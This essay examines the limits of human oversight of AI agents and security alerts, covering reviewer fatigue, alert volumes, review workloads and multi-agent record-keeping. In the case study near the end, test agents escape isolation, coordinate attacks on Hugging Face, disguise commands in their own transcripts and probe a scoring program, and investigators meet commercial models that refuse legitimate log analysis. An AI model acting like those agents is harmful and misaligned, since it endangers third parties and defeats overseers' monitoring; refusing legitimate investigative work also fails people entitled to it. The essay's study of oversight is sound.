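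The comparison between careful code reviewers and other respondents is also imprecise. Careful reviewers had 0.77 times the odds of often approving some action without close review, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42. They could therefore be considerably less likely to do this than other respondents, or slightly more likely. Although the survey is good evidence that many careful reviewers approve actions without close review, it is weak evidence that this habit is unrelated to how carefully they read code.

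### Why some reviewers do so much better than others

Bono's control group caught about 82% of malicious emails without help, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Both groups were paid to make security-related judgements on a screen, and no single difference between the tasks explains such a wide gap.

The rarity of dangerous commands probably made the testers' results worse without being the main cause. Each tester met one planted command in a whole session of prompts, whereas one email in five was malicious. But the volunteers who matched addresses at a slow pace did as well at 5% prevalence as at 20%, and players found 27% of items rarer than one in 600, about twice the testers' detection rate. The testers also did badly near the start, before they had seen enough harmless prompts to learn that danger was rare.

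The evidence the reviewer has probably matters more. For each email, Bono's analysts could open screenshots, a list of links, images of the linked pages, and safe copies of attachments. They spent about two minutes on each email, and judging it was their whole job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone trying to finish something else. A firewall prompt would give the engineer more to work with if it listed payroll and the customer records among the systems the change would expose, but the engineer would still have to read it.

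Higher stakes help reviewers notice rare dangers, but only to a limited extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. Bono paid analysts between $35 and $85 for good-faith work, depending on speed and accuracy, which gave them reason both to check each email carefully and to hurry. An engineer would lose a lot if payroll leaked, but any given click is unlikely to cause a leak, and the pressure to restore payments is present every time.

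Reviewers need expertise to understand a command before they can object to it, but expertise does less to stop them from missing dangerous commands that rarely appear. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to this effect too, and describes it as stubborn. Seniority may not help either. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the others, and Bono suggests this is because junior staff spend more of their day on reported phishing. If so, a senior engineer who rarely reads firewall rules could review them less well than a junior one who reads them every week.

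Repetition is the hardest feature to judge from these experiments because most of them were short. Performance fell after about 20 minutes in the flight simulator and in the last ten minutes of the 40-minute address task. Bono's analysts read 25 emails in under an hour with a tool they had never used. An analyst who has used the same agent for six months and seen it be right thousands of times might check its alarms much less carefully than they did. None of these studies tested working engineers over months, with full evidence about each command and dangerous commands as rare as they are in practice.

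## Whether reviewers can keep up with volume and speed

Reviewers who can recognise a dangerous action still have to reach it in time. Bono's phishing analysts spent about two minutes on each email, and a small team facing thousands of alerts a day can't spend that long on each one. The evidence mostly supports the complaint that security teams and code reviewers have more to read than they can manage. But published figures on alerts differ so widely that the size of the problem depends on what is counted, and some teams could probably read everything they receive.

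### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explained why using a hypothetical network of a few dozen computers that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging something a user or program did. Two intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records contain traces of an intrusion.

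Suppose a detector flags 99% of the malicious records and only 0.1% of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

false alarms = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 20 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 2%

Catching the last 1% of malicious records would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 17%, and even at 0.001%, about a third of the alarms would still be false. Treating every ten records as one event would greatly reduce the work by cutting false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 100, but only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

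Axelsson thought that a security officer would lose faith in a system if even half its alarms were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships.

### What security teams receive

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alerts from a security operations center at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitoring tool raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of them were connected with successful attacks.

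If all nine members of the SOC had spent an eight-hour day reading alerts, each would have had about 11 seconds per alert at the lower figure and two seconds at the higher one. They didn't try to read them all. From 2020, a router dealt with some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the internet address involved.

The 0.01% figure makes the analysts' task look harder than it was, because a single attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, an attacker took over one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database and used it to attack machines elsewhere. The server's attempts to log in to those machines set off 1,069 alerts, and an analyst only had to take one of them seriously to catch the attack. But the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

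Nearly half of the alerts (49%) were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched something that had a legitimate explanation. At least another 27% came from real attacks that failed. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic had already heard about benign triggers from analysts when they surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* (2022). The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, which they concluded mostly reflected benign triggers, not faulty tools. In one case, a customer sold a product whose name contained "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data. Every sale set off an alarm, but the SOC couldn't switch the alarm off without missing real attacks on databases.

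The rule was doing what its designers intended, so more accurate detection would not have prevented that alarm. To interpret the alarm, someone had to know what the customer sold, much as the university analysts who used the Companion had to know that students set up tunnels.

It is unclear how many alerts reach people each day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic study of AI in security work, finds no standard benchmark. It cites reports ranging from a few hundred to well over ten thousand, but also a source that puts the median organisation at about 100 and the largest at nearly 1,000. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a security operations centre that received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025. Hundreds of them still needed manual investigation after software had removed duplicates and low-priority alerts. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting alerts at different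 stages.

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveys security operations centres (SOCs) every year. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, draws on the 2025 survey to report that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and adds that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. SANS discloses that a company called TandemTrace sponsored the paper. Fuchs also calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to give each alert ten minutes, while one with 100 alerts a day would need about two.

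Surveys imply very different times for investigating a security alert. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports an average of 75 minutes, based on a survey commissioned by a seller of security AI. At that rate, 100 alerts a day would occupy about 16 analysts working eight hours each. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes another commercially sponsored survey, in which the average organisation had seven staff for 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. In an eight-hour day, that would leave each person about two minutes per investigated alert. The two surveys can't be using the same definition of "investigate", so a percentage of uninvestigated alerts is of little use without one.

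Staffing was still the top challenge for security operations centers (SOCs) in the 2026 SANS survey, despite the spread of AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. SANS (2026) also found that executives and practitioners disagreed fundamentally about how well their SOCs worked, so the people who set staffing levels may not know about the shortage.

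### How filters hide the overload

Most SOCs deal with excess alerts by having software remove or rank them before analysts see them. A filter can always make the queue short enough for analysts to handle. But as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out, a system that dismisses every alert creates no work for analysts and misses every attack. Judging a filter therefore requires knowing both the share of alerts that reach people and the share of attacks it dismisses.

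*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of such software from 2015 to 2026. One system, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% and almost never underestimated an alert's risk. Another system found 99.6% of the highly critical alerts in one organisation.

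But only a small share of the studies tested software in real SOCs, and the survey found little reported testing against attackers who try to make their activity look harmless to the filter. Some of the better field results come from the survey team's own studies, and the team had colleagues without a stake in those studies grade the evidence. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support letting AI make security-critical decisions alone.

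By one account, a filter in production may typically suppress no more than 2% of malicious alerts. A filter within that limit could still hide a whole attack, because its mistakes are probably clustered. For example, a filter that has learned to treat one kind of login failure as harmless could dismiss a thousand such alerts from the same intruder. If its mistakes were scattered, it would rarely hide a whole attack, because most of the attack's other alerts would get through.

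People also write filters. An analyst tired of the furniture alarm might set the rule to ignore that customer's website. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exclusions accumulate in collections of detection rules and tend to stay there. In the Expert Insights survey, two in five respondents had disabled or considered disabling a detection rule because they couldn't keep up with its alerts. A SOC that looks well staffed may therefore have a shorter queue because it has stopped looking for some attacks.

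### How many reviewers fifty agents need

Permission requests from AI agents are easier to count than alerts, since an organisation can decide how many to send. The number of people it needs is:

reviewers = agents × tool calls per hour × escalation rate × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose the retailer runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, and 10% of the calls go to a person who spends two minutes on each. That makes 100 requests an hour and 200 minutes of reading, enough to occupy 3.3 reviewers working without breaks. Covering every hour of the week would take 14 people on 40-hour contracts, before holidays and sick leave.

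The figures are invented, but the formula shows which ones matter. If each request took ten minutes to review, which might be reasonable for a shared firewall rule, about 17 reviewers would be needed at a time. At the original review time, sending 1% of calls to a person instead of 10% would keep one reviewer busy for 20 minutes an hour. Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of reviewers needed, so a company that can add agents in an afternoon will soon need reviewers faster than it can hire them unless it lowers the escalation rate.

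Averages also understate the problem. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of alerts from intrusion detection systems, argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges rather than the usual load. Suppose the retailer employs four reviewers at a time, slightly more than it needs, and a failed deployment doubles the requests for one hour. By the end of that hour, 80 requests are waiting and a new one will wait 40 minutes. The reviewers have only 40 spare minutes an hour between them, so they need another four hours to clear the backlog. During those hours they will be under pressure to click through requests faster, even though something has just gone wrong.

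### A model of a tiring reviewer

The staffing formula treats the hundredth review as being as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what might happen if reviewers tire. A reviewer catches every danger for the first *C* reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond *C*)

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every danger up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. Suppose agents propose 200 actions in a shift, with the dangerous ones spread evenly. A reviewer who reads all 200 catches 38% of the dangers on average. One who reads only 50 catches an average of 87% of the dangers in those 50, but misses any in the other 150.

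| Arrangement | Dangers that reach a reviewer | Dangers caught overall |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads all 200 | 100% | 38% |
| One reviewer reads 50 chosen at random | 25% | 22% |
| One reviewer reads 50 chosen by a filter that keeps 90% of the dangers | 90% | 78% |
| Four reviewers read 50 each | 100% | 87% |

The filter doubles the share of dangers caught, but only because it is good at selecting dangerous actions. Picking 50 actions at random does worse than having one exhausted reviewer read everything. With these numbers, a filter has to keep at least 43% of the dangers to be worth using. Hiring three more reviewers works better than the filter but costs four times as much in wages.

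Turan acknowledges choosing the shape of the curve without fitting it to measurements of people, so these results aren't evidence about how people behave. The model assumes fresh reviewers are more reliable than Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. It may also overstate how fast people tire, and it doesn't allow for rest. If reliability fell a quarter as quickly, one person who read everything would catch 62% of the dangers, and a filter would have to keep 64% of them to do better. The model also leaves out the effect of rarity, which would probably favour the filter.

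Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions that an AI had scored for risk. With *C* at 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to a person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the person saw everything. The 64% can't be generalized to real work, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. But the result does show that reducing a reviewer's load somewhat can be safer than reducing it drastically, in this case because the AI that scored the actions was too weak to be trusted with most of them.

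In the model, an attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones that need approval. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to a person, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the attacker needs more than 100 harmless actions to have any chance. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy. These figures again depend on the assumed curve, but an organisation could reduce the risk without knowing the true curve by limiting how many requests one agent can send in an hour.

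### Code review at twice the load

A study of code review provides better evidence of what overloaded people do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

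The company reached the target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
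| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on how much careful review people will do, however many pull requests arrive. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so one would expect reviewers to have more to say about each. Still, a silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add.

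The percentages understate how much more code went without human review. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterward. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%.

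These results count against the prediction that reducing human review quickly leads to broken software. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the old human reviews may never have caught much. But a merge rate can't measure the quality of review, because a lenient reviewer merges more. A revert happens only when someone notices a problem, so a change like the retailer's open firewall rule, which causes no errors, would have counted as a success. He et al. accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

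The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Its AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Reviewers apparently did not approve code more readily because an AI wrote it. But there was more to review, and toward the end of the study the company began to approve some changes automatically.

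### Strangers' code and strangers' reports

Public code shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

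Comments from human reviewers fell much further. By June 2026, the number per thousand lines of code had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes labelled as AI-assisted and to 46% for unlabelled changes. The fall in both suggests that reviewers had less time for everything, though some of the unlabelled changes may have involved AI too. Even careful reviewers may also leave fewer comments per line on longer changes.

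Other studies of open-source software have partly conflicting results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review, and that contributors who did not own the code had these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied attracted more comments, on average, than those from people. The extra comments might mean closer attention or just that the code needed more correction, both of which require someone's work. The explanation may differ between projects.

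Maintainers, often volunteers, review the changes submitted to a project and decide which to accept. They can't easily reduce their load by changing an escalation rate, because strangers decide how much to send them. An AI reviewer doesn't clearly help. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer. At any given time, pull requests from people were about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed them. Pull requests from bots that Copilot had reviewed were about 21% less likely to merge than pull requests without a Copilot review. The bots' changes may have been worse to begin with, but they stayed open longer, so maintainers still had them to deal with.

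The same problem is worse for reports of security flaws. AI tools let someone write a convincing report in seconds, while a maintainer may need an hour to establish that the flaw does not exist. Suppose a project receives ten genuine reports and ten mistaken ones a month, and AI-written reports raise the mistaken ones to 90. At an hour each, the work grows from 20 hours to 100, and the share of genuine reports falls from half to a tenth. As with Axelsson's detector, the maintainer then has less reason to expect that any one report is real. The maintainer still can't safely ignore the reports, because a real flaw might affect everybody who uses the software.

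### Attacks that finish before anyone looks

Extra reviewers can clear a queue, but they can't always act before an attacker does. In the attack on the supercomputing centre, the intruder connected to the vulnerable database at 3:42 a.m. and had downloaded files to the server by 3:44. Any response that depended on waking somebody would have come too late to prevent the download, but it could still have limited the attacker's later use of the server to scan other machines and guess passwords.

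Most attacks last longer than two minutes. *SherAgent* reports a manual examination of 596 alerts, which found that most attacks finished within four hours, while a few lasted more than a day and the longest about a month. The supercomputing centre detected 66% of its successful attacks on the same day, so about a third went unnoticed for longer. These figures come from different SOCs and periods, and "the same day" could mean ten minutes or ten hours. Still, a team that takes most of a day to detect an attack will often find that it has already finished. If an investigation takes 75 minutes, an analyst can complete about three in four hours.

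The full investigation took much longer, 53 days on average at the supercomputing centre, and 65% of the attacks needed more than one analyst. But this delay is usually acceptable, because once the organisation has cut off the intruder, people can spend several weeks carefully working out what the intruder took and how they got in.

Cutting off the intruder may have to happen automatically, but false alarms make organisations reluctant to allow it. Before thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, its new security tool detected their malware and raised an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company's analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs avoid automatic responses for the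 same reason, which is that they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

Whether a decision can wait depends on what happens in the meantime. While an agent's request to change a firewall awaits review, the retailer may lose sales, but the customer records stay protected. When an intruder is already inside, waiting gives them more time, so the software can take minor, reversible steps, such as isolating a laptop, and an analyst can check them afterward.

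Isolating the payment service is harder to decide. In the earlier example, asking a person first saved an average of £10,000 per request. If each minute of waiting costs an average of £250 in damage from real intruders, asking stops being worthwhile after 40 minutes, which is how long a new request would wait after the one-hour surge in the staffing example. A rule that requires a person's approval can therefore be right on a quiet afternoon but not on a busy night, unless urgent requests go to the front of the queue or to someone with no other requests to answer.

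The retailer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. If an agent's firewall change takes effect after sixty seconds without an objection, a 40-minute backlog means every such change takes effect unread. If an unanswered request counts as a refusal, the same backlog delays repairs but lets no unreviewed change through. For a suspected intruder, the safer default is usually a temporary block, which an analyst can then confirm or lift.

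## Whether reviewers can see what happens across a distributed system

An engineer with enough time, skill and attention could tell from the request that the rule that would open the retailer's firewall to every address is dangerous. Other changes look harmless however closely the engineer reads the request, because the fact that makes them dangerous is in another service, another agent's instructions or another company's logs. An engineer reviewing one of these changes lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

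### Where the missing facts are

Suppose the agent asks to admit only the new version's addresses, the narrower request that a careful engineer would prefer. Payments start working and the engineer's dashboard turns green. But the same rule also covers payroll, which now accepts connections from public-facing servers. Nothing at payroll breaks, so the payroll team has no reason to look. An outage like Amazon's is easier to trace because users can tell that something has stopped working.

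The purpose of a task can also get lost when one agent delegates to others. Suppose the engineer tells a coordinating agent to get payments working without giving any other service new access. The coordinating agent asks a network agent to restore the database connection, and the network agent asks a third agent to add some addresses to a rule. The third agent's prompt accurately describes its own instructions, but the coordinating agent had already left out the condition about other services. The engineer might remember that condition, but a colleague covering the approval queue that evening has never seen it.

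Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, trace such losses to agents passing each other free-form text, which leaves the receiving agent to guess what the sender omitted. Receiving agents also tend to treat another agent's request as though a person had approved it. The paper cites a study in which miscoordination between agents accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

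Another problem arises when the logs belong to different organisations. The retailer's log records that the engineer approved a change. The cloud provider's log records the change itself, and the partner company's log records a connection from an unfamiliar machine a week later. Even if all three are complete and correct, a reviewer needs all of them, and a way to match their entries, to learn that the approval led to the connection, and the partner may not know whom to ask for the other two.

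Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. For example, on Monday an agent puts customer records under the firewall rule used for payments, which is stricter than their old rule. On Tuesday another agent turns off the records' password check for a test, because the firewall keeps outsiders out. On Wednesday a third agent changes the payment rule to let in a supplier's network addresses so that the supplier can investigate a payment fault. Each change is sensible given what its reviewer knows, but by Wednesday the supplier can read every customer's record without a password.

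A reviewer who judges 50 changes a week one at a time makes 50 decisions. Those changes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are irrelevant, but to rule one out, the reviewer must know something about every service involved.

### Oversight saturation and illegible records

In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government's industry department, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, also in Australia, sort deployments by how much authority covers all the agents involved. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The retailer moves from the first arrangement to the second when its agent starts dealing with the partner company's agent, and the retailer can then no longer inspect or stop everything by itself.

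"Oversight saturation" is their term for agents acting faster, and in greater numbers, than overseers can follow. Each added agent creates more activity to review, while reviewers develop automation bias and approval fatigue and may eventually lose the skills to judge the work. Saturation can last a long time before a failure reveals it, and it can happen even where one organisation controls every agent.

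Reid and colleagues mainly propose limiting each reviewer's load, with a separate limit for each level of risk. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the load went over the limit, the system would have to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserve some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. Reviewers would have tools to search agents' records and the authority to stop or reverse actions.

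The framework cites research on reviewer fatigue but reports no test of these controls. It therefore does not establish what review load is sustainable, or how many more dangerous actions reviewers would catch if they stayed within it. An organisation could at least find out for itself by planting errors, as the framework proposes.

Lighter workloads would not help the colleague who never saw the engineer's original instruction. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, "oversight illegibility", in which every agent keeps a readable log but no log contains the whole chain of decisions. They propose that agents hand over work in a fixed format that states the objective, sender, receiver, delegated task and relevant context. Reviewers would also get a map of which agents had exchanged information. An organisation could test this by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs and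 counting the handovers they missed. The retailer can require this format for its own agents, but it needs the partner's agreement to extend it to the partner's agents.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but some got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

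This is how the case looked from each company:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents enter its production systems | Staff have not detected the attack |
| 13 July | The attack ends | Staff have still not detected it |
| 16 July | Publishes a notice, without knowing who ran the agents | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about its own network and sees no link to the breach |
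| 20 July | Confirms that credentials found by OpenAI match ones the attacker took | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

The date Hugging Face detected the attack is less certain than the table might suggest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the attack was detected "earlier this week", which means Monday the 13th at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday the 11th. Both would be right if software raised the first signals over the weekend and staff acted on them on Monday. Hugging Face later made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which fits this explanation.

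Hugging Face had enough information from its own systems to stop the intrusion. The AI software that sorts its security signals had connected several of them and flagged the attack. The company could see that an autonomous system was carrying out thousands of actions, but not which model powered the system or who was running it. It reported the attack to the police.

OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers. The two companies made the connection within a day of comparing their evidence, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

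Although Hugging Face had stopped the attack by the third day, the nine days between the break-in and the attribution mattered because a victim can shut agents out of its own systems but can't switch them off. On 19 July, agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's network.

### Warnings that people did see

The case is weaker evidence of limits on what reviewers can see than it first appears, because people at OpenAI had seen important parts of the problem beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through an internal software store. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

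On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. Responders found that someone had administrator-level control of it, took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Tests of this kind resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents set up the message board they later used to coordinate the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the earlier board at the time or understand what the communication meant.

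The responders had the relevant fact on 27 June, eleven days before the later board appeared, but it did not reach the people in the same company who could have acted on it. Any message board among agents that were supposed to be isolated was reason enough to stop the test, so nobody had to read all the traffic. Reading it all would have been hopeless, since 70,000 messages at ten seconds each take about 194 hours and the later board was active for only about five days.

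A reviewer who saw the agents' individual actions would have had plenty to object to. OpenAI later ran the reviewing model from its coding product on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it chose the records knowing what had happened. Steps that look harmless can in principle combine to cause harm, but this incident better illustrates scattered evidence and poor judgement about warnings.

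All of these dates for events inside OpenAI come from the company. Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

### Reconstructing the attack afterwards

Investigators struggled to establish what had happened even after the attack on Hugging Face was over. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The company built it partly from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Its staff retrieved those logs while fighting the intrusion, and the account would have been less complete without them.

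Hugging Face's first attempt to analyse the logs failed because commercial AI models refused to process the attack commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

Wijk and colleagues had much better access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data also omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity.

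Some transcripts were also misleading because agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful substitutions, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts.

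The attack's purpose was harder to determine than the agents' actions. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. A victim's logs can show which files an intruder opened, but investigators often have to guess why.

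Delegation made this harder still. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with that coordinator. Someone reading only one of those nine agents' transcripts could have seen an agent doing what another agent asked, with no person anywhere in the chain.

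### The delay in the Medicare case

A second case involving OpenAI's agents took far longer to come to light. The agents accessed Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, so the first part of the delay was a failure to detect it. OpenAI then told the government 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. It may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but it already knew that the access had occurred. These dates don't show whether anyone responsible for Medicare's systems had noticed anything.

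In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the intrusion within days, but attribution took until the ninth day. Notification followed immediately, so requiring companies to report sooner would have made little difference. In the Medicare case, such a rule could have saved weeks.

### When the reviewer is cut off

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a reviewer who can't telephone someone for missing information, as the reviewers discussed so far might. On a submarine, a technician who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons would also watch a security display for nearly a thousand networked devices. Some of its warnings concern faults that the crew can't repair at sea, and others never clear.

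Conklin and colleagues propose software that estimates how busy the technician is from data the submarine already collects, without sensors on anyone's body. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high workload. For each alert, the software would then either handle the alert on its own and keep a record, ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the case to a team on shore.

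Fewer minor alerts would get through when the technician was busy. The software would raise alerts more readily when the submarine's communications were open, because an outside attack would be more likely then. The technician can consult the shore team only while communications work. In a shallow, crowded passage under radio silence, the technician would have the least attention to spare and nobody to consult.

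Conklin and colleagues also claim that the conditions that raise the workload cut off outside help. Their rules only partly support this, because they rate the workload as low when the submarine is deep and hardest to contact, and as high near the surface, where it can communicate unless it is keeping radio silence. High workload and isolation coincide in some situations, including dangerous ones, but not in all.

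The proposal's central claim, that data about the surroundings can predict when a person will review less well, is untested. Conklin and colleagues call it "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result" and say that their thresholds still need calibration. They accept that little of the idea would remain if the data predict nothing beyond what the AI's own confidence scores do.

Something similar can happen on land. During the October 2025 outage, some Amazon customers could not open a support case. If the retailer's network failed, its engineer might face a flood of requests while the chat system, the service inventory and the partner's contact page were all offline. An estimate based on the number of services down might reflect the engineer's situation better than a count of open alerts, but nobody has tested this either.

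### What records, identifiers and notices could repair

Better records would help most with delegation. If every request carried the engineer's original instruction and a list of the agents it had passed through, the colleague covering the queue would see that other services were not supposed to gain access. If the request also listed every service behind the firewall rule, the colleague would see payroll. The retailer should keep these records where agents can't alter them, given what happened to some of the ExploitGym transcripts.

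More records also give reviewers more to read, and they don't solve the problem of combinations. Testing the outcome is more promising. OpenAI recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to try to break the protections they depend on, partly because security gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. After each change, the retailer could have a program try to read a customer record from the supplier's network without a password. On Wednesday night the attempt would succeed, and the retailer would learn of the danger without searching 19,600 combinations for the three changes responsible. But the test works only for a harm that somebody has thought of, and the retailer can't freely run it on the partner's systems.

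Shared identifiers would make it easier to match logs from different companies. Each action could carry a code for the agent, the task and the organisation responsible, so that a partner company could see whose agent had connected and whom to contact. OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same credential for the software store, and a log entry with a shared credential can't by itself show which agent acted. OpenAI removed that credential from new jobs in early July.

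In the Hugging Face investigation, the stolen credentials, the storage account and the server address happened to serve as identifiers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its own data. If Hugging Face had already found the server address and mentioned it then, OpenAI might have recognised it three days earlier than it did. A breach notice is more useful when it includes such technical details.

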